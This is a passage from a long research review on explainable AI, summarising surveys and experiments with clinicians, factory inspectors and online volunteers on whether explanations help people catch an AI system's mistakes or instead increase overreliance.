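| never make an error in treatment planning | −0.25 |
| never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |

Physicians rated explanation highest, and the order of the ratings hardly changed among the course participants who answered again afterwards. Teach and Shortliffe conclude that physicians will reject a system that gives advice dogmatically, however accurate it is. This conclusion goes beyond their survey, in which nobody had to choose between an accurate system without explanations and a less accurate one with them. A doctor might also give "never make an incorrect diagnosis" a low rating simply because no colleague meets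 that standard either. Almost half of the physicians had no experience with computers, so they had to imagine the system they were rating.

Teach and Shortliffe also recommend that a system justify its advice in terms that are "understandable and persuasive", although persuasion is a risky aim when the doctor has to catch the system's mistakes.

### A preference for short lists

More recent studies present people with working explanations. *Stakeholder-centric explanations for black-box decisions* (Haas, Hegestweiler and colleagues, 2024) describes work on a system at the car manufacturer BMW. Dealers can send BMW "goodwill" requests, which ask it to help pay for repairs that the warranty doesn't cover. Software with fixed rules could process only half of about 689,000 past requests, and human assessors had to decide the rest. A black-box model trained on past decisions can recommend what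 share BMW should pay, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. Staff were reluctant to use it because they couldn't check whether it followed company strategy or find out why it disagreed with an assessor.

Haas and colleagues surveyed assessors, technical staff and people who check the model, such as managers. In the first survey, which described several kinds of explanation in words only, people found all of them useful and showed little preference. The researchers suspect that many hadn't understood the differences. In the second, 23 people compared four designs based on feature attribution, with example cases. About half chose a text that ranked the most important inputs and added some of the decision logic, and assessors favoured it most strongly. The researchers had expected people to prefer rules, because the company already used a rule-based system. They now think this system had become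 so complicated over a decade that it put people off rules.

Clinicians also like short attributions. For *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) recruited 39 nurses and physicians from two American university health systems. The clinicians looked at five synthetic patients whom a neural network had rated at high risk of dying or needing intensive care within 24 hours. For each patient, they saw a feature attribution, a counterfactual explanation and a rule. On a scale from −2 to +2, their average agreement that they understood the explanation was 0.88 for the attribution, 0.67 for the counterfactual and 0.66 for the rule. Thirty of the 39 wanted to see only the top few inputs in an attribution.

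The attributions had the advantage, though, of often containing more information, because they included the five inputs with the most credit and any others that the counterfactual or the rule mentioned. The counterfactuals may also have suited the task badly. For example, clinicians were told that the patient would no longer count as high-risk with a lower heart rate and less supplementary oxygen, which describes a healthier patient but not how to treat this one.

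In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, a smaller Italian study by Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025), ten clinicians each saw predictions of whether Covid patients needed a hospital bed, for ten real cases. They rated three kinds of explanation for how understandable they were and how much they helped with the decision. SHAP, the attribution method based on Shapley values, was rated highest, followed by a small decision tree fitted around the individual case. A Bayesian network, which represents the probabilistic links between variables, was rated lowest, although it was the only interpretable model in the study. Following Rudin's advice to use interpretable models therefore doesn't guarantee that clinicians will find them comprehensible, though Bergomi and colleagues acknowledge that the training video may have explained the network poorly.

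### Different jobs and different explanations

In the Italian study, infectious disease specialists preferred SHAP in 72% of cases. Emergency doctors preferred it in only 44% and chose the decision tree in 36%. One emergency doctor liked the tree because it resembled the mental flowcharts that emergency staff use. Brown and colleagues found that physicians considered explanations more important after trying them, while nurses' opinion didn't change. The researchers suggest that nurses follow set protocols more often, so knowing the reasons for an alert has less effect on what they do next.

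In the BMW survey, by contrast, assessors, managers and technical staff gave similar answers. But two of the three groups had only six members, so the survey could easily have missed a difference. The managers preferred to look at individual cases, as the assessors did. This surprised Haas and colleagues, who had expected managers to want an explanation of the model as a whole.

Job titles don't fully explain which explanations people prefer. Bergomi and colleagues had pairs of clinicians with similar experience, one from each of two specialties, rate the same explanations, and no pair reached even moderate agreement. In Brown and colleagues' study, 18 of the 39 clinicians wanted to see several types of explanation together. A developer could start with a format that suits the job and let people switch to another.

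In the doctoral thesis *Reimagining explainability in expert contexts*, Simkute (2024) argues that the design of an explanation should also depend on the risk and the time available. Simkute reviewed earlier research and found that experts often reject explanations as too technical or irrelevant to their task.

### Something to act on

For *eXplainable AI Interfaces With (and for) Expert Operators* (2025), Hashmati, Wärnberg and colleagues interviewed five control-room operators at a paper mill, then designed and tested an interface with operators. One of the operators' main tasks is to control how much lignin, a component of wood, remains in the pulp. Their adjustments usually take several hours to have an effect, so the software forecasts the lignin level hours ahead. The operators wanted brief, direct messages and didn't want to spend much time on the system. One suggested that it should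 respond to an operator's input by asking a question or proposing a different action. A ranking of sensors by their influence on a forecast would not meet that request unless it also helped the operator decide which setting to change.

An explanation is sometimes useful because it directs people to something they have missed. In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) interviewed five of the nine psychologists who screen patients for a Danish online clinic while they tried a model on four invented patients. The model uses questionnaire answers to recommend treatment for depression, panic disorder, social phobia or a specific phobia. The psychologists found one patient hard to assess because the scores on every questionnaire were low. The model recommended treatment for a specific phobia, and the explanation showed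 that this was mainly because the patient had answered yes to a question about having a phobia. Several psychologists had overlooked that answer. This advice was unusually easy to verify because they could immediately confirm the answer in the patient's record.

The psychologists also asked for things that no explanation of this model could give them. All five wanted to see the patients' own written descriptions of their problems, which the model did not use. One noted that a patient can look clearly depressed from the scores while the text shows that the clinic should turn the application down. The psychologists also wanted evidence of how often the model is right. They were willing to let it send clear cases on to an interview, but not reject anyone.

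Some requests conflict with the preference for short attributions. One psychologist complained that the explanation "doesn't tell the story why the item is important". The EXPLAIN Project's *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries*, a guidebook from an EU-funded project that ended in 2025, similarly says that understanding causes is crucial in many industrial uses. A SHAP list doesn't provide causes, just as MYCIN's tetracycline rule didn't mention the tooth damage it was meant to prevent. Operators seem to like the list because it is quick to read, but then to notice the missing causes when they have to make a decision.

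The studies' findings on graphics also differ. BMW's assessors preferred text, while the Danish psychologists relied most on a graph of the model's estimates for each treatment. This may be because the two formats conveyed different information. The text gave reasons for a recommendation, whereas the graph showed how certain the model was and whether two treatments had similar estimates, which would take longer to explain in words.

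### Getting corrections back to the model

Operators also want the system to learn from them. At the paper mill, they were much more willing to give feedback when they could see that it had an effect, and they expected to be able to give it quickly. At BMW, an assessor who disagreed with a recommendation but hadn't been given the reasons for it could say little more than that it seemed wrong, and a developer can't work out from that what to fix.

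The wish to correct a system's reasoning is at least as old as MYCIN. In a 1973 article that influenced MYCIN's developers, G. Anthony Gorry wrote that a program should identify the steps in its deductions so that an expert could correct them. In MYCIN, a correction could mean rewriting one rule. Retraining a complex black-box model can take hours or days, according to the EXPLAIN Project, so an operator who corrects a forecast in the morning may see the same mistake in the afternoon. The guidebook also warns that operators, unlike designers, often don't distinguish the model from the explanation. An operator might therefore mark a correct forecast as wrong because a separate explanation method described it badly.

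Operators' corrections can be wrong. A pulp operator may not know for hours whether the forecast was right, and a goodwill payment has no objectively correct amount. A plant should therefore compare corrections with later outcomes, where it can, before using them to retrain the model. It could still tell the operator at once that someone will review the correction, and later report whether the correction changed anything.

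### Why a preferred explanation may not help

Surveys and interviews are good for finding out what a system lacks. A test of the Danish model's accuracy would not have revealed how much psychologists rely on patients' own words. But survey and interview answers are weak evidence that an explanation helps people notice mistakes.

Attributions increased trust the most, and Brown and colleagues count this as an advantage. But all five patients were supposed to look high-risk, and an expert had confirmed that they did, so the clinicians had no false alarms to catch. An explanation that made people trust every prediction would have scored just as well. At BMW, the typical response to the statement "I would follow the contribution suggestion for the cases because of the explanation" was "agree". This is desirable only if the suggestions are sound. Haas and colleagues, whose study BMW funded, warn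 that more trust may lead to over-reliance.

In the Italian study, Bergomi and colleagues chose the cases so that half of the predictions were wrong, meaning that they differed from what doctors had actually decided during the pandemic. The clinicians knew that some predictions were wrong, but on average they agreed with 86% of all the predictions. Even if they accepted every correct prediction, they must also have accepted 72% of the wrong ones (36 of every 50). The explanations may not have caused this, because the wrong predictions came after the correct ones and seem to have involved harder patients, and no group worked without explanations. But the high ratings clearly did not mean that the clinicians could spot errors.

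Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested directly whether ratings predict performance. They showed online participants 24 photographs of meals, along with a simulated AI's judgements of whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. The AI was right 75% of the time. For half the meals, the explanation listed the ingredients the AI had recognised. For the other half, it showed four photographs of meals the AI had classed as similar.

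In one experiment, 183 people saw the correct fat content of meals and had to predict the AI's answer. Researchers often test explanations with prediction tasks like this one. Participants trusted and preferred explanations that showed similar meals. In another experiment, people had to judge the fat content themselves with the AI's help, and they trusted and preferred explanations that listed ingredients. Yet they were better at recognising the AI's errors when they saw similar meals. Researchers therefore could not have relied on the prediction task to learn which explanations people would prefer when making decisions, or on those preferences to learn which explanations helped people catch errors.

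One likely reason is that predicting the AI's answer forces people to study the explanation, while someone making a decision can ignore it. Similarly, an engineer who can predict the pump model's output may still not use that understanding during an alarm. Interviews can also make people study explanations more closely than they would at work. Buçinca and colleagues had people think aloud while deciding, and found that this may make them put in more effort than usual. The Danish psychologists and two of the Italian clinicians also thought aloud, so the same may be true of them.

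The experiments show that ratings can mislead, but they covered one everyday task and two kinds of explanation, which is too little to establish how often this happens. A developer choosing between two displays for the pump could ask engineers which they prefer, but should also plant some false alerts and count how many the engineers catch with each display.

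## Laboratory experiments on whether explanations improve decisions

Researchers have run many laboratory experiments on whether explanations improve decisions, usually with volunteers from online platforms. In the standard design, researchers randomly assign volunteers to decide alone, with the AI's advice, or with the advice and an explanation. The task has known answers, so researchers can compare how often each group is right.

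If people who saw advice with explanations make better decisions than people who decided alone, the advice itself may account for the whole improvement. Only a comparison with people who saw the same advice without explanations isolates the effect of the explanations, because nothing else differs between these two groups.

Even that comparison doesn't show that an explanation helped anyone spot an error. Suppose volunteers are right 60% of the time and the AI is right 80% of the time. Volunteers who see the AI's advice without an explanation might follow it in a random half of cases and score 70%. An uninformative explanation that persuaded everyone to always follow the AI would raise the score to 80%, even though nobody had caught any of the AI's mistakes. To rule this out, researchers can report separately what people did when the AI was right and when it was wrong. They can also use an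 AI that is no more accurate than the volunteers, so that people gain nothing by always agreeing with it.

Early studies often used an AI that was much more accurate than the people it advised. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) listed eight studies in which explanations had raised people's accuracy, and concluded that in every one the AI alone would have done better than people with its help. In one of these studies, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time.

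### Watching a model err, and seeing how it works

Some researchers worried less about overreliance than about algorithm aversion, the problem that Hatherley and colleagues raise against black boxes. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey introduced the term in 2015. In their experiments, people were less likely to choose a statistical model over a human forecaster if they had watched the model make forecasts, even when they had seen it do better than the human. They had also seen it make mistakes, and people seem to lose confidence in a model faster than in a person who makes the same mistake.

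If people reject models partly because they seem opaque, showing people how a model works should make them follow it more. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments that tested this. About 3,800 people estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with help from a model that added up fixed amounts, such as $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Some people saw these amounts, and others saw only the predicted price. The model used either two inputs or eight. Everyone saw the same facts about the same apartments and the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

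In the first experiment, people who saw the workings of the two-input model were best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed it no more closely than people who used the eight-input model with its workings hidden. Both groups would have done better, on average, by copying the model's price than by adjusting it.

The researchers then showed participants an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model badly overpriced it because the two extra bathrooms added $700,000. People who could see the model's workings gave estimates closer to this inflated price than people who could not. The same thing happened in a second experiment, where the researchers divided all prices by ten in case New York prices had confused people.

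Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers on the screen had distracted people from the apartment. In the third experiment, people priced every apartment before they knew there would be a model, and seeing its workings no longer made them worse at correcting it. In the fourth, people who saw a message that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms corrected the model's price more than people who didn't, and the disadvantage of seeing the workings essentially disappeared. For the pump, a line such as "few pumps in the training data had readings like these" might therefore help more than a list of weights.

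These results come from laypeople and a handful of unusual apartments, but they count against the argument that operators must understand the model. The model was interpretable, its explanation was perfectly faithful, and people understood it well enough to predict its output. They still missed its largest mistakes more often than people who knew nothing about how it worked. The experiments also give a reason for caution about Rudin's advice to prefer interpretable models. Such a model can help developers find its faults, and the researchers used the visible weight on bathrooms to design the apartment on which it failed. But an operator who looks at the same weights during a decision may not find the fault.

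The third experiment also complicates the claim that people are averse to advice from algorithms. Participants who saw the black-box predictions labeled "Human Expert" followed them no more and no less than those who saw them labeled "Model". The researchers think this is because participants had a dozen apartments in which to get used to the advice.

### Explanations that make people agree

Bansal and colleagues used an AI that was about as accurate as an unaided person, so that people would gain no advantage by just agreeing with it. In their experiment, 1,626 people judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. The AI got 42 of 50 reviews and 13 of 20 logic questions right.

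Some people worked alone, others saw the AI's answer and how confident it was, and the rest also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation was usually the words that had most influenced the AI, highlighted. One version highlighted only the evidence for the AI's answer, another also highlighted the evidence for the opposite answer, and a third included the opposing evidence only when the AI was unsure. For the logic questions, the explanations were short arguments that one of the researchers wrote based on a preparation book.

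People who saw the AI's answer and confidence did better on all three tasks than either people or the AI alone, a result called complementary performance. On beer reviews, for example, people scored 82% alone, the AI scored 84% alone, and people with this help scored 89%. Adding highlights for the AI's answer gave 88%. No kind of explanation significantly improved people's results on any task beyond showing the answer and confidence. Phrases that a researcher picked by hand as the most convincing did not significantly improve results either, so poor explanation software is probably not the reason.

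On beer reviews and logic questions, explanations for the AI's answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and these changes cancelled out in the average. In the terms of the earlier calculation, both *f* and *d* fell.

Book reviews were an exception. When the AI misjudged a review, people who saw highlights were about 5% more accurate than people who saw only the AI's confidence. Bansal and colleagues point out that most people found the misjudged reviews easy. They also told participants the correct answer after each review, so people may have seen the AI make obvious mistakes and become wary of it.

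Everyone in the experiment who saw the AI's answer also saw its confidence, which is a demanding baseline. Adding explanations to that single number, which most software can already produce, brought no measurable benefit. The experiment didn't test whether explanations help when no confidence score is shown.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge the prices of used cars with help from an AI that used photographs and technical specifications. The AI was right 75% of the time. Written explanations raised people's accuracy by making them follow the AI's advice more often, whether or not it was right.

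Some participants also saw what the AI had concluded from the photographs and from the specifications separately. When the two conclusions agreed, these participants followed the advice more, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right equally often when the conclusions conflicted. Seeing a conflict didn't change their decisions. An engineer might similarly be reassured when a vibration model and a temperature model agree, even if both learned from the same faulty records.

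Explanations may make people both less and more likely to accept an AI's mistakes. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, by Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 200 people sorted items by price with an AI's help, some with feature attributions and some without. The researchers measured how often people gave up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one. People who found the system transparent did this less, other things being equal. But they also tended to think the AI more competent and to hold it more responsible for the result, and people with these attitudes gave up correct answers more often. The researchers controlled only who saw explanations, so the links between attitudes and behaviour are correlations. If the shift in responsibility is real, though, it undermines the argument's first step, that the operator is answerable for the decision. An engineer who feels that a well-explained alert is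 the software's decision has less reason to check it.

### Making people think first

One possible reason for these results is that people don't read the AI's explanations closely. They form an early opinion of how good the AI is, then treat the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. If so, a better explanation won't help unless something makes people think about it.

Doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt their snap judgements. Psychologists call such measures cognitive forcing. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them on people receiving AI advice. In one, people had to answer before they saw the advice and could then change their answer. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the advice. In the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button.

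The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. The table shows how well participants identified the ingredient with the most carbohydrate.

| Result | No AI | Advice and explanation shown at once | Advice and explanation with cognitive forcing |
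|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

For meals that the AI got wrong, people without the AI found the right ingredient about half the time, while people shown its advice and explanation found it only 8% of the time. Cognitive forcing recovered some of this loss, but less than half, and its three versions did not differ significantly.

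Cognitive forcing also didn't improve the overall score. The AI was right about three quarters of the meals, and the averages imply that people's accuracy on those meals fell from roughly 72% to 67% with cognitive forcing. That would cancel most of what they gained on the other quarter. Whether cognitive forcing is worthwhile depends on how serious each kind of error is. At a plant where a missed breakdown is expensive and a second look is cheap, managers might not want engineers to form their own view before seeing a reassuring forecast if the engineers then trust their own mistakes. They would, however, want engineers to check an alert that is often wrong.

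People disliked the designs with cognitive forcing, which protected them from the AI's errors, and rated them as more complex. Those who trusted and liked a system more did worse when it was wrong. Cognitive forcing also benefited people who enjoy hard thinking, a trait psychologists measure with a short questionnaire, more than it benefited others. When the AI was wrong, those people got the whole task right, both ingredient and substitute, in 11% of cases with cognitive forcing and 2% without it. For everyone else, the figures were 6% and 3%, a difference that could be due to chance.

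Everyone in this experiment who saw the AI's advice also saw an explanation, so the fall from 49% to 8% shows the harm done by wrong advice with an explanation. The experiment did not test whether wrong advice alone would have done less harm.

### When checking becomes cheap

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) give a more optimistic account of why people don't check. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. In the experiments with meals, for example, checking a list of ingredients takes about as much work as judging the meal from scratch, so an explanation saves no effort. By this account, people should use an explanation more when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check.

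To test this, the researchers had people choose which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people also saw the AI's route drawn through the maze. If the suggested exit was wrong, the route crossed a wall somewhere.

In small and medium-sized mazes, people followed wrong suggestions about as often whether or not they were shown the route. In the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, showing the route clearly reduced overreliance. A written version of the same route ("left, up, right...") seemed no better than no explanation, because people had to work out each step on the maze themselves. When the researchers coloured the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall, none of the 15 people in that group followed a wrong suggestion.

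People also followed wrong suggestions less often when each correct answer earned them 50 cents rather than one cent. This suggests that overreliance is partly a choice, which employers can make more or less attractive. For example, an engineer whose manager counts only production line stoppages has little reason to spend ten minutes checking an alert before leaving the pump running.

These experiments are good evidence that explanations can reduce overreliance, but mazes make explanations look more effective than they are, because the researchers made sure that every wrong answer came with a visible mistake. A feature attribution for a false pump alert usually looks as sensible as one for a true alert, with high vibration listed first in both.

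Fok and Weld generalize from this difference and argue that an explanation can produce complementary performance only to the extent that it lets people verify the answer. Their evidence is a table of 29 results from earlier experiments. They judged that the explanation didn't allow verification in 24 of them. In 21 of these, people and AI together failed to beat the better of the two working alone, and in the other three they did just as well with no explanation. In the remaining five, which included the mazes and several kinds of question answering, the explanation did allow verification, and people and AI together beat either one alone.

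The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld knew the results when they sorted the explanations, and verifiability is a matter of judgement. They put the short arguments for Bansal and colleagues' logic questions in the group that people can't verify, although a careful reader could check an argument's logic. One of the five successes, a trivia quiz, is also open to dispute, because Bansal and colleagues, who include Weld, had earlier listed it among the studies in which the AI would have done better alone.

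Older research on groups of people supports this idea. Psychologists have found that a group does well on puzzles when a member who knows the answer can demonstrate it to the others. The others must know enough to recognise a correct solution. Verifiability therefore depends on the operator as well as the explanation. For example, an engineer who can use a vibration meter can check the explanation "The motor-side bearing is worn", but an office manager cannot.

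Fok and Weld also make a testable prediction. Suppose people have to decide which of a maze's three exits is nearest. Drawing a route to the AI's chosen exit shouldn't help them much, because they would still have to find the other two routes, but drawing the shortest route to each exit should help a lot. For the pump, the equivalent would be to show the evidence for a faulty sensor next to the evidence for a worn bearing, much as Miller's evaluative AI does.

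Fok and Weld also object to the usual definition of appropriate reliance, because it judges people by whether the advice turned out to be right. Suppose a person who is right 60% of the time is unsure and follows an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. In the one case in 100,000 where the AI is wrong, the usual definition calls this overreliance, even though following the AI was the best choice. Fok and Weld prefer to ask whether people follow the AI when they should expect it to do better than they would. The difference matters most for forecasts. An engineer who stops a pump with a true 70% risk of failure has not made a mistake, even if that pump would have survived.

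### Highlights in a chocolate factory

Factory inspection is well suited to testing verifiability, because a heatmap can point to a fault that the inspector can then see. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2024) reports two experiments that simulated inspection in a chocolate factory. Participants decided whether moulds contained faulty bars and always knew whether the AI had classed the mould as faulty. For half of each experiment, they also saw highlights on the areas behind the AI's decision, so comparing the two halves isolates the effect of the explanation.

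People worked faster with highlights, and they made fewer errors when the AI had found the fault and marked it correctly. When the highlight marked an intact area and the fault was elsewhere, they did worse than with no highlight. Recordings of their eye movements showed that this was because people with highlights spent less time searching the rest of the mould and looked at the actual fault less often, though individuals varied a lot.

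A misplaced highlight can be especially harmful when the AI's verdict is right. If the software correctly classes a mould as faulty but highlights a perfect bar, an inspector who checks only that bar may pass the mould. Fok and Weld describe this as advice that is right for the wrong reason. An inspector who rejects the explanation has to search the whole mould, so the explanation saves no time.

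*How explainable AI affects human performance* (2025), a review of 68 user studies, also found that heatmaps can improve people's performance but often make no difference or do harm. They helped less often in tasks about the image itself, such as finding a fault, than in tasks about the AI. The AI's accuracy strongly affected the results, but the method used to produce the heatmap had surprisingly little effect. A factory choosing between two heatmap products should therefore probably focus on how often each one marks the right place.

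### What the experiments show together

Single experiments can mislead, so several researchers have pooled them. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies in which people had to choose between set answers. Studies measure performance on different scales, so Haag converted each result into an effect size, roughly

$$g=\frac{\text{average score with explanations}-\text{average score of the comparison group}}{\text{standard deviation of the scores}}$$

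The standard deviation measures how much individuals' scores vary. If it is 10 percentage points, an effect size of 0.5 means that the group with explanations scored 5 points higher.

| Comparison | Effect size | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Advice with explanation against no help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Advice with explanation against advice alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| – in studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
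| – in studies with some concerns | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.25 |
| – in studies at high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |

People who saw advice with an explanation scored 5.2 points higher than people with no help, but only 0.9 points higher than people who saw the advice alone, so most of the benefit comes from the advice. With the same standard deviation of 10 points, and if scores follow a bell curve, a random person who saw an explanation would outscore a random person with no help about 64% of the time and a random person with advice alone about 53% of the time.

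Even the 0.9 points may be an overestimate, because studies at higher risk of bias reported larger benefits. A study is at risk of bias if, for example, the researchers don't say how they assigned people to groups or leave out many participants afterwards. In the studies at low risk, the effect was 0.05, which is not significantly different from zero. Without the four studies at high risk, the overall effect falls to 0.07 and is no longer significant either. An earlier analysis with far fewer studies, *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022), also found that explanations had no effect beyond that of the AI's predictions.

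These figures measure effects on overall accuracy, so they can be near zero even when explanations change behaviour, as in Bansal and colleagues' experiment, where explanations made people accept more right advice but also more wrong advice. Haag also had to group plain advice with advice that included a confidence score, although an explanation has less to add to the second.

The type of explanation made no significant difference. Compared with advice alone, the effect size was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for similar examples (interval −0.14 to 0.27) and −0.02 for counterfactuals (interval −0.26 to 0.21). These two intervals are wide, so one type could still be moderately better than another.

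Haag suggests that whether an explanation helps depends on "cognitive fit", an idea from research on information displays. People solve problems better when the form of the information matches the mental work they have to do. For instance, a graph is good for spotting a trend, and a table for looking up an exact figure. Similarly, a counterfactual might help an engineer who wants to know which setting to change but not one who wants to know whether an alert is false. If each type of explanation suits only some tasks, the types will look alike when results are averaged across tasks.

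This is a sensible reading, but Haag's analysis compared types of explanation and didn't measure how well each fitted its task. The effects may also vary less than they seem to. The comparison with plain advice included 68 results, and five unusual ones accounted for most of the variation. Without those five, the average effect was still only 0.10, and the remaining results varied little more than they would by chance. In the tasks researchers have tried so far, explanations mostly seem to help slightly or not at all. Verifiability can explain this as well as cognitive fit can, because few of these tasks came with explanations that people could check.

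### Feedback, and the better of the two partners

In a larger analysis of 106 experiments, published in 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone compared people and AI working together with whichever of them was better alone. On average, the combination did worse. It tended to do better than either alone where people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone where the AI was more accurate. Neither explanations nor confidence scores changed this. The result fits the earlier calculation, in which an operator finds it harder to improve on a more accurate AI.

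In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue that this conclusion is too pessimistic because the experiments gave people little chance to learn. They reviewed the 74 papers behind the analysis and found that the typical study had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice. Only 10 papers included feedback on the correct answer.

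When people had explanations but no feedback, they and the AI together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone, with an effect size of −0.31. When people had both, the estimate was +0.30, but its interval (−0.18 to 0.48) included zero. Feedback made no clear difference when people had no explanations. Berger and colleagues take this to mean that people need to learn how reliable an AI is before they can use its explanations well.

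They acknowledge that this is a correlation. None of the studies varied feedback within an experiment, and those that gave it may have differed from the rest in other ways. Bansal and colleagues gave people feedback after every answer and found that people and AI together did better than either alone, but this was also true without explanations. A study like that can make it look as if explanations help when combined with feedback, even if they contributed nothing. Many workplaces also lack feedback. For example, an engineer who repairs a pump before it can fail does not learn whether it would have failed.

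### How far the volunteers resemble operators

Most of these experiments use laypeople. In Raees and Papangelis's review of appropriate reliance, 20 of the 22 studies used novices. An experienced engineer may notice a suspicious explanation that a volunteer would accept, or may be so used to the software that they stop reading its explanations. Experiments with laypeople can't show which is more common, so experiments with factory workers and clinicians on their own tasks are better evidence.

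The stakes were also low. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues paid participants a flat fee of $1 to $2.50, regardless of their answers. A 50-cent reward made people check mazes more carefully, so someone who could lose a day's output might check more carefully still. But an engineer may also have three other alerts open and a supervisor on the phone, distractions that participants didn't have.

Many of the systems in these experiments are simple or old by 2026 standards. The apartment model added up two or eight numbers, the maze and meal AIs were simulations, and Bansal and colleagues used a language model from 2019. Newer systems can give reasons in fluent sentences, which might make their errors easier to find or merely make their advice more convincing.

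The AI in these experiments also made far more errors than most workplaces would tolerate. It was wrong about a fifth of the mazes and a quarter of the meals, and researchers often deliberately matched its accuracy to the volunteers'. The high error rate is useful for studying how people respond to wrong advice, because each volunteer sees several examples in half an hour. But someone who works with a system that is right 99% of the time might see one error in a week, after hundreds of explanations that gave no reason for doubt.

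## Experiments with factory workers and clinicians on their own tasks

Fewer experiments test explanations on people who do the work for a living. These experiments can show whether professional knowledge helps people use an explanation. Most are short sessions with cases researchers chose, so they reveal little about habits that form over months.

### Circuit boards at Siemens

Explanations were unusually helpful at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) asked the workers of one shift to inspect photographs of 200 circuit boards, 28 of which had a defect, such as a missing component. The workers had 35 minutes, or about ten seconds per board, and could compare each board with a photograph of a faultless one.

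An AI gave every board a quality score from 0 to 100. The researchers told the workers that a score below 90 meant a defect was more likely and that the AI could be wrong, but not how often it was wrong. The analysis covers 48 workers, who had almost 14 years' experience on average. The researchers had randomly assigned 22 of them to see only the score and 26 to see the same score plus a heatmap that coloured the suspicious parts of the board.

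The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of defective boards that a worker rejected and the share of faultless boards that the worker approved. Someone who approved every board would be right 86% of the time but have a balanced accuracy of only 50%. Balanced accuracy was 88.6% for workers with only the score, 96.3% for workers with the heatmap, and 95.6% for the AI alone. Of the 26 workers with the heatmap, 19 beat the AI. Workers with the heatmap also found 93% of the defects, against 82% for the other group, and were no slower. On the scale that Haag used to pool experiments, the difference in balanced accuracy between the two groups is about 1.0, compared with Haag's average of 0.09.

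The heatmap improved both kinds of decision that an operator makes about an AI's answer. The last two rows of the table are illustrative calculations of the joint accuracy of an operator and an AI. They use the earlier formula with the workers' rates and assume the AI is right 95% of the time.

| | Score only | Score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Right AI answers that workers followed | 93.5% | 98.6% |
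| Wrong AI answers that workers overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% |
| Ratio *d*/*f* (must exceed 19) | 13 | 69 |
| Joint accuracy | 93.1% | 98.5% |

Without the heatmap, the workers would catch most of such an AI's errors but still make its decisions worse overall, because they also overrule 6.5% of its right answers. With the heatmap, they would remove more than two thirds of its errors. The actual AI judged 195 of the 200 boards correctly (97.5%), and the same calculation with that figure gives an accuracy of 93.3% without the heatmap and 98.6% with it. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, explanations tended to make people accept more of the AI's answers, whether they were right or wrong.

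According to the paper's supplement, the AI made only five errors: three false alarms and two missed defects. Both figures for wrong answers therefore come from judgements of the same five photographs of boards. The 86.4% is 95 of 110 judgements, and the 96.9% is 126 of 130. Other errors might have been much harder to spot.

Senoner and colleagues also left out eight workers. Six of them had run out of time, and five of those six were in the group without heatmaps. These exclusions don't explain the benefit of heatmaps, which was slightly larger, at 8.1 points, when everyone was included. A more serious limitation is that 14% of the boards were defective, which is more than inspectors usually see, and both groups might do worse when defects are rarer.

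### The same help for radiologists

Senoner and colleagues repeated the experiment with 113 American radiologists, who looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed at least one. All the radiologists saw a score from an AI, and some also saw a heatmap. Balanced accuracy was 79.1% for those who saw only the score, 83.8% for those who also saw the heatmap, and 82.2% for the AI on its own.

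This looks like a smaller version of the factory result, but it came about differently. Radiologists with heatmaps followed more of the AI's right answers (82.1% against 72.4%) but overruled fewer of its wrong ones (50.8% against 57.7%). The second difference might be chance, since this AI also made only five errors, but there is no sign that the heatmaps helped radiologists catch them.

Both groups found 90.4% of the lesions, so the benefit came entirely from fewer false alarms. Judging from the published averages, radiologists without heatmaps reported a lesion in about 14 of the 43 clear X-rays, and those with heatmaps in about 10. The AI reported one in only three, but it missed two of the seven lesions, while the average radiologist missed fewer than one.

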